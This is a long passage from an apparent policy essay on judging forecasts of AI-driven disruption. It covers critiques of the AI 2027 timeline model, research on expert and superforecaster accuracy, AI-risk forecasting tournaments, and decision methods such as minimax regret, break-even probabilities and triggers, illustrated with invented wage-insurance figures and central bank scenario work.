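So AI becomes able to complete tasks of unlimited length after just over four years, whatever its starting point. The effect of the starting point is easy to calculate for a target of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

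| Current task length | Doublings needed | Time at a constant 5 months each | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 11 | 55 months | 34 months |
| One minute | 17 | 85 months | 42 months |

Starting with an AI sixty times less capable delays its forecast arrival by two and a half years on the constant path, but by only about eight months on the accelerating one. titotal objected that because the model is so insensitive to present-day abilities, its short forecast comes mostly from the curve its makers chose, and that the data do not clearly favour that curve. titotal also found places where the published description did not match the code.

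The forecasters justified the accelerating curve by arguing that a person who can do a one-year project can usually manage a two-year project, so the later doublings may need less new skill than the early ones. That argument is sensible, but it is common-sense projection and doesn't lead to a figure of 10%. They corrected some of the errors and defended the general approach. In December 2025 they released a replacement model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

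The episode gives some support to Cowen's demand for peer review, since a careful outsider found problems that readers of the scenario had missed. It also shows that criticism can work without a journal. titotal could find the problems because the forecasters had published their equations and code, whereas nobody could have found a similar mistake in a bare statement that programmers have until 2027. But the simulations had made the forecast look better supported than it was. Thousands of runs produced a smooth distribution of dates, and a reader could easily have taken its width for the full uncertainty, when most of the doubt was about which curve to use.

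### Leaving model-land

In *Escape from model-land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith warn against treating a model's probabilities as real-world probabilities. They use "model-land" to mean a world where the model's assumptions are true and its probabilities are therefore correct. The 5% that an economist gets from 10,000 simulated economies is a probability in model-land. Whether it also holds in the United States depends on how closely the simulation resembles the country, and running the simulation another million times won't make the resemblance any closer.

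Thompson and Smith describe two ways to judge how far to trust a model. One is to compare its forecasts repeatedly with what happened, using data its makers had not seen, as weather forecasters can do every day. The other is to rely on expert judgement, which may be the only option for rare or distant events.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used such judgement in its 2013 report. It collected temperature projections from many models, took the range that contained the middle 90% of them, and called this range "likely", a word it reserves for a probability of at least 66%. The panel thought the models could share errors, so it allowed a chance of up to one in three that the real temperature would fall outside the range, even though only one in ten model results did. It chose the 66% by judgement and did not calculate it from an equation. The climate models rest on well-tested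 physics, which models of AI and employment lack.

Many readers skipped this step with World3, the computer model that Recht criticises. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution up to 2100, and published the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). In the standard run, population and industrial output grow and then collapse during the 21st century. The book presented its graphs as general tendencies, not exact predictions, and attached no probability to a collapse. But it sold millions of copies, and many people remember it as a computer's prediction of the end of growth.

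Researchers at the University of Sussex soon found that the collapse in the model depended heavily on pessimistic assumptions about technology. When they let the supply of usable resources and the control of pollution improve by a percent or two each year, the collapse moved far into the future or disappeared. Optimists and pessimists had been arguing about whether such improvement would continue since before anybody built a model. It was useful to work out the consequences of the pessimists' assumption, but the model's curves made that assumption look like a finding.

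The minister from earlier sections can use the Anthropic model without staying in model-land, if she keeps the model's contribution separate from her own. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to AI like that in the extreme scenario. In that case, she thinks, there is a 75% chance that wages adjust slowly enough for unemployment to pass 10%. Within the model her probability is 7.5%. But she trusts the model only 60%, because it leaves out financial crises and falling demand. If it is wrong about how the economy works, she would put the probability at 15%. Her forecast is

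0.6 × 7.5% + 0.4 × 15% = 10.5%

More than half of the 10.5% comes from the part that assumes the model is wrong. She can't learn whether 60% is the right amount of trust by working further with the equations, but she might learn it from the next few years. The model predicts how many firms will use AI, how much time it will save and how long displaced workers will search for jobs, all of which people can measure. If AI use and time savings follow the extreme path until 2029 but dismissed office workers still find new jobs within three months, she should trust the model's account of unemployment much less, even if it was right about AI.

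## How forecasts made without models have turned out

The minister had a model to help her, but she still reached her 10.5% mostly by judgement. Researchers have scored many such judgements over the past few decades. Almost none concern anything like unemployment caused by AI, so it matters how accuracy changes as questions become longer-range and less familiar.

### Judgement against formulas

In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and four colleagues published a review of 136 studies in which professionals and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the professionals did substantially better in 6% to 16%, depending on how Grove's team compared them.

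That record is discouraging for judgement, but it comes from subjects in which an analyst can fit a formula to many past patients, which nobody can do with past transitions to powerful AI. Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) used simpler formulas that needed much less data, such as assuming that past frequencies would continue. Tetlock asked specialists for the probabilities of political and economic events up to five years ahead and compared their answers with these formulas. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) recall that the specialists had trouble beating the past-frequency rule on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, and that they also struggled to beat people from other fields. But Tetlock and his co-authors reject the popular summary that the experts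 did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, because the book never showed that.

Simple rules such as "nothing will change" are hard to beat partly because large changes are rare. US unemployment passed 10% in two of the roughly 33 , 28-month periods since 1948. A forecaster who gave this a probability of zero every time would have a Brier score of 2/33, or 0.061. One who knew the true frequency and gave 6% every time would score 0.057, which is only slightly better, even though the first forecaster could never have warned of a slump. A forecaster who scores slightly worse than the "nothing will change" rule may therefore still give more useful advice.

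### The Good Judgment Project

Starting in 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments. The questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and let them use any method they liked. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports the scores of the team's regular participants. The last column below, which is not in the article, gives the pair of probabilities that would earn a perfectly calibrated forecaster the same score if she used only those two.

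| Group | Average Brier score | Equivalent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 25% or 75% |
| Trained people working in teams | 0.136 | 16% or 84% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 10% or 90% |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year. Most stayed ahead in later years, when their scores should have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. They were fairly numerate and well informed about foreign policy, though not necessarily experts, and they used whatever evidence suited the question. The project also chose people at random for a one-hour course on base rates, common biases and extrapolating trends, and those who took it made better forecasts from then on.

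This is the best evidence that informed judgement can produce informative probabilities without an explicit model of each event. However, the project won by using a formula to combine many people's forecasts. The formula gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the result away from 50%. The forecasts were also short-term, made on average 76 days before a question closed, and every question needed an outcome that the organisers could judge clearly.

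### Whether the digits carry information

Kent's "poets" would have said that the difference between 60% and 70% was bogus precision. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 of the project's forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions. They divided the 0–100% scale into equal categories, moved each forecast to the middle of its category, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. With two categories, for instance, every forecast below 50% became 25%.

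| Average increase in error | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31% |
| Superforecasters | 40% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases in error are large because their errors were small before rounding. Someone who gives 2% to an event that does not happen has a squared error of 0.0004, and rounding the 2% to 25% raises that to 0.0625. Rounding to two categories had a smaller effect on a typical question, where it raised the superforecasters' error by 142%.

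Friedman and colleagues also worked out how many probability categories each person could use before finer distinctions stopped improving their score. Superforecasters averaged about eleven, while an ordinary participant of average accuracy could use about four. These figures partly depend on how many questions a person answered, because small differences are easier to detect with more answers.

Most scenarios of disruption involve low probabilities, where the results are mixed. When Friedman and colleagues changed all forecasts below about 14% to 7%, the superforecasters' Brier scores became 86% worse on average. For participants as a whole, the average Brier score became slightly worse but the typical one improved a little, and under the logarithmic score both improved. So the difference between 3% and 10% is probably informative when a superforecaster gives the estimate, but the evidence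 gives much less reason to think so when the forecaster lacks that track record.

### People against epidemic models

In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) compared human judgement directly with models. For 21 weeks from October 2020, they asked volunteers to forecast the number of cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. They compared the volunteers' combined forecast with the combined forecast from other research teams' models, using a score that rewards narrow ranges only if they contain the outcome.

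In forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 11% lower than the combined models' for cases, but 26% higher for deaths. This is probably because deaths follow reported cases after a delay, so a model can calculate many of the next few weeks' deaths from infections already on record. New cases depend more on how people and governments behave, which a reader of the news can sometimes anticipate. A simple model that assumed the virus would keep spreading at its current rate did 40% worse than the combined models on cases.

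The crowd was small, though, with a typical forecast combining the answers of six people. Only two people took part every week, both of whom co-wrote the study. In a British follow-up in the summer of 2021, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, the crowd did about as well as Europe's combined models on both cases and deaths, although the result depended on details of the scoring. Some participants forecast how many people each infected person would infect, and software calculated cases and deaths from their answers. This mixture of judgement and modelling matched direct forecasts on cases but did worse on deaths.

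The models also disagreed with one another. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, thirteen teams' forecasts of the same epidemic differed considerably. A government that prefers a model to judgement still has to decide which model to use, and at the start of an epidemic it may not yet have one to choose. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports expert forecasts collected from mid-February 2020, before anyone had published a large computer model of the US outbreak.

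People seem to do better against models when the event is familiar. Bosse and colleagues mention earlier research in which people predicted two American flu seasons better than computer models did, but did slightly worse than the models on chikungunya, a disease almost unknown in the Americas before the outbreak they were forecasting. If that pattern is general, judgement loses some of its advantage when an event is new, which is also when data for a model are scarcest.

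Longer forecasts of COVID-19 turned out badly. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) describes an April 2020 survey that asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public for forecasts for the rest of the year. The experts' median forecast for British deaths by the end of December was 30,000, and the public's was 20,000. The official count was 75,346. The experts came much closer than the public on infections, with a median forecast of 4 million compared with the public's 250,000. The later estimate was 6.4 million.

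Recchia and colleagues also asked experts and members of the public for ranges that had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. Across four questions, a well-calibrated person's ranges should contain three of the true figures on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, and the public's about 0.5. Forecasters who give a range to avoid the false precision of a single number can therefore still be overconfident. These experts answered quickly and were mostly not the people advising ministers, so a careful panel might have done better.

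### Twenty-five years ahead

Scenarios of social disruption often cover longer periods than any forecasting tournament. A study by Tetlock and colleagues is a rare test of such long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 they asked a total of 47 people, some of them specialists, which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. They could not score all the answers until 2022.

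| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New nuclear powers** | | | |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Changes of border** | | | |
| Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The "base rate" rows show the score for giving every country the frequency that turned out to be correct. No forecaster could have known that frequency in advance, so beating this score is an achievement. The specialists' error on nuclear weapons was still half that of the base rate after 25 years. Expertise made no difference on borders, and all forecasters' advantage over the base rate shrank from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25 years. Error grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

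So accuracy declines with time, but at different speeds for different subjects. This contradicts the strongest form of Cowen's claim that no one is good at predicting the long term, but the sample is very small. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers (India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea after its first test in 2006), so the specialists' lead depends heavily on three cases. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects so that forecasters would have what they call a "sporting chance".

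Workers' share of national income also changes slowly, and a forecaster might predict it reasonably well in ordinary times. But someone who expects AI to end people's influence over the economy is predicting that this share, which barely moved for a century, will start to fall quickly. The study offers little evidence about such forecasts.

The forecasters made a systematic mistake that matters for AI. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance is 1 − 0.9² = 19% over ten years and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% over 25. Most people who began with 10% or more raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this formula implies. Risk can fall over time, so a smaller increase can be correct, but a person who gives mass unemployment a 10% chance by 2031 and 12% by 2051 should explain why the risk drops so much after 2031.

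Tetlock and colleagues also asked about nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists scored better, but a single outcome cannot show whether 5% was the better estimate.

### Experts and superforecasters on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The two groups were still far apart after months of argument. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert ended with a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the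 published medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Other surveys show a similar spread. In one from December 2024, cited by the commentator Richard Hanania, AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of them gave 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes that outsiders, who could normally trust an expert consensus, don't have one to rely on here.

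The institute then brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the range to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions whose answers might change their minds, but expected even useful answers to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. The groups were closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, for example by making people very unhappy. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance, and the worried group gave it 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon the harm would come and what form it would take.

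Combining the two groups' forecasts into one number gives very different results depending on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, and the geometric mean is about 1.5%. Averaging works well in tournaments, where many people's errors point in different directions. It helps less when two groups each agree among themselves and at least one of them is badly wrong.

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

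| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 for each of the four outcomes. Together, the four results are only slightly stronger evidence for trusting the experts about AI than one result alone, because a single mistake about the speed of progress would have caused all four errors. If the results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied to give about 65, which would be strong evidence.

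The forecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters therefore did not underestimate technology in general, and assuming that it always moves faster, or always more slowly, than people think would not correct their forecasts.

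Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. As individuals, they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that it also beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

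The institute had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero. This weakens an argument that some people had made for the lower estimates, based on the tournament's use of reciprocal scoring. Before any outcomes were known, this method rewarded forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the people who did best at this also gave the lowest probabilities of disaster from AI. But forecasters can predict each other's answers well and still be wrong about the world. The summary also mentions Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, whose estimate of the risk from AI was far above the tournament's.

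### Newer forecasts, closer to social disruption

Many of the tournament's AI questions were about test scores, which are weak evidence about jobs or governments. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's ninth survey included questions about financial losses from cybercrime, the decline of democracy in the ten largest economies, and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

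These questions are much closer to the scenarios. A decline in democracy is one way people could lose influence, and a published rating of countries could settle whether it had occurred. As with unemployment, the rating would not show whether AI was responsible. A repeated survey can also show which group moves towards the other as evidence arrives, even on questions that will take decades to resolve.

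Tetlock is also part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project Harford mentions in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses of many sizes. In its forecasts, the chance of AI killing about a tenth of the world's population is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The chance of a catastrophe from any cause is 8.5% by 2050.

That 8.5% covers the period to 2050, while the forecasts in the 2022 tournament ran to 2100. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 8.5% by 2050 would become about 24% by 2100, which is above the median expert's 20% and far above the median superforecaster's 9%. The AI forecasters' estimate therefore seems less reassuring than it first appears, unless they expect the danger to fall after 2050.

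AI systems can answer thousands of questions, so they could build a track record quickly, especially on the smaller losses. But their agreement with human forecasters would be weak confirmation, because the public text they are trained on probably includes many human estimates of the same risk, and their answers may partly repeat them.

### Stories graded afterwards

Some published scenarios are detailed enough to compare with later events. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI progress. He predicted that in 2025 an AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. Meta announced a system that ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in November 2022, more than two years earlier than he expected.

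His social predictions are much harder to grade. He described an internet divided into ideological territories, each with its own censorship and AI-assisted propaganda. Readers could disagree about whether this is an accurate picture of 2026 or an exaggeration, because the story contains no test that would settle the matter. Open Philanthropy describes the same difficulty with older long-range forecasts, which are often too imprecise to judge. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if, for example, a government stops publishing the relevant figures.

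Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress in AI had moved at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At a constant 65%, an event set two years after the scenario's publication would happen about three years and one month after it.

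They deserve credit for publishing a result that showed events moving more slowly than their story predicted. But people who grade their own predictions decide which statements count, how to weigh them, and whether a loosely worded one came true. The measured shortfall is therefore more trustworthy than the verdict that the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Neither result tests calibration, because the story describes one course of events and gives no probabilities for its parts.

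*AI 2027* makes few claims about society in 2025, so the grading mostly covers technology. It is more specific about 2026, when it has the stock market rising by 30% and 10,000 people joining a protest against AI in Washington. The Dow Jones index was still close to its starting level in November 2026, so the stock market forecast was failing by that measure. *AI 2027* could be right about what AI systems can do and wrong about how investors or voters respond.

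### How far the skill carries over

Suppose a superforecaster gives a 10% chance to US unemployment passing 10% by June 2028 because of AI. In October 2026 that date was about 20 months away, eight times the average forecast horizon in the Good Judgment Project. Her record is still relevant to parts of the question, such as whether Congress passes emergency spending or a central bank cuts interest rates, because these resemble the political and economic questions on which superforecasters did well.

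Her record is a poorer guide to how well she can predict the speed of AI progress. For the four outcomes in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while experts gave 24.6%, about two and a half times as much. If her probability for AI's abilities is too low by the same factor, her final probability will be too, even if her other estimates are accurate.

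The AI experts did better on that step, but this does not show that they can forecast dismissals or recessions. An expert who correctly predicts the next model's test scores may know no more than anyone else about how a bank's managers will use the model. Expertise does not guarantee accuracy even within the expert's own subject. In the long-range study, specialists in nuclear weapons forecast their subject better than non-specialists did, but specialists in border disputes did not.

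It therefore makes sense to get the estimate for each step from the people with the most relevant record. AI researchers and trend lines can inform the estimate of what AI will be able to do, labour economists can estimate how firms will respond, and good generalist forecasters can estimate what governments will do. Someone still has to judge how the steps affect one another, and nobody has a record of doing that for a change as large as the one in CitriniResearch's memo. Forecasters have even less of a record on a gradual loss of human influence, because they have only begun to answer checkable questions about parts of it.

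Some better evidence should be available in 2030, when the next group of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored. One is about the share of people in richer countries who will be in the labour force. The participants also forecast the progress of AI, so the institute can then check whether those who were right about the technology were also right about the labour force.

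## How scenarios without probabilities can guide decisions

If AI might put many people out of work before 2030, a government has to decide how to protect them before anyone can check how accurate forecasts of those job losses were. It can compare policies using scenarios alone, or with only a rough idea of how likely each scenario is.

Suppose a government can do nothing, set up wage insurance, or start a large permanent programme of retraining and public jobs. The wage insurance covers part of the lost pay when people lose a job and take a worse-paid one, and it expands automatically when unemployment rises. Disruption from AI may be mild, substantial or extreme. If the government does nothing, the country loses nothing in the mild scenario, $100 billion in the substantial one and $500 billion in the extreme one. Wage insurance costs $10 billion to run and averts 40% of any losses. The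 permanent programme costs $120 billion and averts 80%. All these figures are invented. The table shows the cost of each policy plus the remaining losses, in billions of dollars.

| | Mild | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Wage insurance | 10 | 70 | 310 |
| Permanent programme | 120 | 140 | 220 |

Each policy is the cheapest in one scenario, so the table alone does not settle the choice.

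### Ruling out an option

Sometimes a table of costs is enough to choose between policies. Suppose officials also propose a version of wage insurance that expands only when parliament votes for it. Each debate delays the payments, so this version averts only 20% of the losses, and redesigning it each time raises the running cost to $15 billion. Its total costs in the three scenarios are $15 billion, $95 billion and $415 billion. The automatic version costs less in all three, which decision theorists call dominance, so a government can choose between the two without probabilities.

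This reasoning fails if a policy changes which scenario happens. Firms might lay people off more readily if they know that payments will start automatically. If the automatic version turned a substantial disruption into an extreme one, it would cost the country $310 billion, compared with $95 billion under the version that needs a vote.

Dominance also rarely settles a large decision, because protecting against a danger usually leaves people worse off if the danger does not occur. It is more useful for ruling out badly designed options before the harder task of comparing the rest.

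### Minimax regret

The government can choose among the remaining options without probabilities by using minimax regret, a rule Savage described in 1951. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much more it costs than the cheapest policy in that scenario. The government finds each policy's largest regret across the scenarios, then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Regret, in billions of dollars | Mild | Substantial | Extreme | Largest |
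|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 30 | 280 | 280 |
| Wage insurance | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Permanent programme | 120 | 70 | 0 | 120 |

Minimax regret selects wage insurance. A minister who wanted only to minimise the worst-case cost would choose the permanent programme, because it never costs more than $220 billion in total. Minimax regret is less pessimistic because it also includes the $120 billion that the programme would waste if little happened.

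However, the result depends on which policies are on the list, including ones that nobody would choose. Suppose an adviser adds a larger programme that costs $150 billion and averts all the losses. It becomes the cheapest policy in the extreme scenario, which raises the largest regret of wage insurance from $90 billion to $160 billion. The original programme's largest regret is still $120 billion, and the new programme's is $150 billion. The government should therefore switch from wage insurance to the original programme, even though the government learned nothing about AI from the adviser's suggestion.

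The list of scenarios matters just as much. If the loss in the extreme scenario were $600 billion instead of $500 billion, wage insurance would have a regret of $130 billion in that scenario, and the permanent programme would again be chosen. Under a rule that ignores probability, the worst scenario determines the choice, however unlikely it is.

### Break-even probability

The government can instead work out how likely a scenario must be for a policy to be worth its cost. Suppose an action costs *C* and averts a share *r* of a loss *L* that has probability *p*. On average it saves *prL*, so it pays when

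*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

If the only possibilities are mild and extreme disruption, wage insurance is better than doing nothing when the probability of extreme disruption is above 10 / (0.4 × 500), or 5%. The permanent programme costs $110 billion more than wage insurance and averts another 40% of the losses, so it is better than wage insurance only when that probability is above 110 / (0.4 × 500), or 55%.

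Anyone whose probability lies between 5% and 55% should therefore choose wage insurance. An economist who says 8% and an AI researcher who says 45% disagree a great deal about the future, but they have no reason to disagree about this policy and could instead discuss how to run it.

Two forecasters who say 3% and 10% are much closer together, but they are on opposite sides of the 5% line. A minister whose evidence supports only a range of 2% to 30% has the same problem, because the range includes values on both sides. The method cannot settle the choice in either case, at least while they consider only two scenarios.

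Including the substantial scenario may help settle whether to fund wage insurance. Wage insurance saves 40% of the loss, so it is worth its $10 billion cost whenever the expected loss is above $25 billion. If everyone accepts that substantial disruption has a probability of at least 20%, that scenario contributes at least $20 billion. Extreme disruption contributes the other $5 billion if its probability is 1%. Both forecasters' estimates and the minister's whole range are above 1%, so wage insurance is worth its cost on any of them.

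They could still disagree about *r*. With the two original scenarios, a sceptic who thinks wage insurance would avert only 10% of the losses from extreme disruption has a break-even probability of 20%. That disagreement is about how well a policy works, and there is more evidence on this than on the future of AI because governments have tried similar policies.

For a gradual loss of human influence, the calculation gives almost no guidance. A rule requiring human officials to make important decisions might cost $10 billion. If the loss it guards against is worth $10 trillion and the rule averts 40% of it, the break-even probability is 0.25%. If the loss is worth $100 billion and the rule averts 1%, the break-even probability is 1,000%, so the rule would cost more than it saves even if the loss were certain. Nobody has a good way to choose between these inputs, and people disagree about whether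 a sum of money can represent such a loss.

### Testing a plan in many futures

A set of three scenarios can easily leave out the one in which a policy fails. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American think tank RAND, proposed searching for such a scenario with a method called robust decision making. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, in which people do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of outcomes.

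Analysts start with a plan and a computer model, and run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions. They look for the runs in which the plan does badly and work out what those runs have in common, without asking which run is most likely. Then they amend the plan and test it again. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

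In an early example of the method, about economic growth and pollution over the 21st century, fixed policies failed in many of the futures tested. A policy that set near-term targets and relaxed them if they proved too expensive had acceptable results in far more. RAND researchers later used the method with a water agency in southern California. The agency's plan failed mostly when the climate became much drier, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground at the same time. The agency could watch for that combination without having to agree on a climate forecast.

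Anthropic's model of AI and employment is simple enough to illustrate the method. Suppose the government's wage insurance expands when unemployment passes 8%. It would expand in three of the four runs in which Korinek and colleagues varied how fast wages adjust in the extreme scenario. In the fourth, where wages adjust at once, it wouldn't expand because unemployment stays low, even though office workers lose the most pay. The government could also expand the scheme when office workers' pay falls 10% below its earlier trend. But wage insurance covers people who change jobs, and in this run many would keep the same job for much less money, so the government would also have to change who can claim.

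As with the model's three main scenarios, the share of runs that succeed is not a probability, so success in three out of four does not mean a 75% chance of working. The method also needs a model that can produce the failure, and this one cannot produce a banking crisis, however many times it is run. Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reports that the consensus among central bankers meeting in Portugal in mid-2026 was that AI could create problems they cannot yet imagine.

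### Signposts and triggers

A government that cannot tell which scenario is coming can decide in advance what to do when it finds out. It can choose signposts, which are measurements, such as the unemployment rate, that help show which scenario is under way. It can then set triggers, the values at which agreed actions begin.

The American economist Claudia Sahm proposed a trigger of this kind in 2019. The government would send people money as soon as the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. This signal had appeared early in each US recession since 1970. It appeared again in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed, partly because unemployment had risen as more people started looking for work. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms, while a higher one would delay payments in a real recession.

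Triggers can help people agree on a policy even when they disagree about the probability. The two forecasters who give extreme disruption 3% and 10% disagree about wage insurance because its break-even probability is 5%. Suppose they agree that a warning sign would appear in 80% of cases where extreme disruption is coming and 10% of cases where it is not.

| | Now | If the sign appears | If it does not |
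|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 3% | 20% | 0.7% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |

If the sign appears, both will put the probability above 5% and want the scheme; otherwise, both will put it below 5% and not want it. They can agree today to wait for the sign before deciding whether to set up the scheme. This plan works only if the government can then set it up quickly enough to avert the same share of losses, which may require some advance preparation.

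Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, made a similar proposal for dangerous AI abilities in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). A company commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delaying the model's release or development if they are not. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure that users could not easily get that help. People who expect the ability next year and people who think it will never come can accept the same commitment, because it requires little of the company unless a model has the ability.

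These commitments need reliable tests of the ability and someone who will enforce them when they become burdensome. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, considered this problem when it drew up a set of AI scenarios. One development it listed was a leading company crossing such a threshold without the required protections. CFG's researchers thought it very uncertain whether the company would find a way to carry on.

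Triggers protect poorly against a gradual loss of human influence. There is no agreed measure to base one on, and each step may be too small to set it off. By the time a trigger went off, the citizens and officials meant to respond might have lost much of their power to do so. A government worried about this scenario has more reason to act before it sees clear signs.

### Central banks and AI scenarios

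The clearest official examples of AI scenarios come from central banks. In February 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, presented three scenarios for the job market. In one, which he called a jobless boom, AI agents and robots replace workers on a huge scale, and the gains go to AI specialists and owners of capital. Most other people become "essentially unemployable", according to AI Coachella Valley's *The Fed Maps Three AI Futures* (2026).

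Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chairman later that year, told a conference in San Francisco in November that the Fed's staff had begun to generate scenarios from simplified models. He called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*), and added that the most accurate one will probably be one the staff have not drawn up.

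Warsh described three paths. In the best, productivity rises and workers share the gains. In another, growth stays above its long-run average while automation raises unemployment, as Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) reports. In the third, investment in AI earns less than expected and the economy slows. None includes the spiral in CitriniResearch's memo.

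Warsh announced no decision based on the scenarios. He had set up a task force on productivity and jobs, and said in an August speech (Federal Reserve, 2026) that its recommendations would come later. In November he told the conference, "Our job is to prepare for whatever comes next", according to CNA's *Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'*.

The Bank of England planned an exercise much closer to the memo. Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported on 5 March, less than two weeks after the memo appeared, that the Bank would examine an AI shock that destroys jobs and businesses. It would also consider adding the resulting loan defaults to its stress tests of banks. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that a committee of MPs had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach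 to AI, and that the Bank disagreed, saying it was already running scenario analysis and simulations.

By October the Bank of England was discussing AI turmoil as a possible subject for its next exercise covering the whole financial system, but had not decided. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in AI valuations and a delay to AI development. In that scenario AI disappoints investors, so the exercise does little to test what would happen to banks if AI replaced their borrowers.

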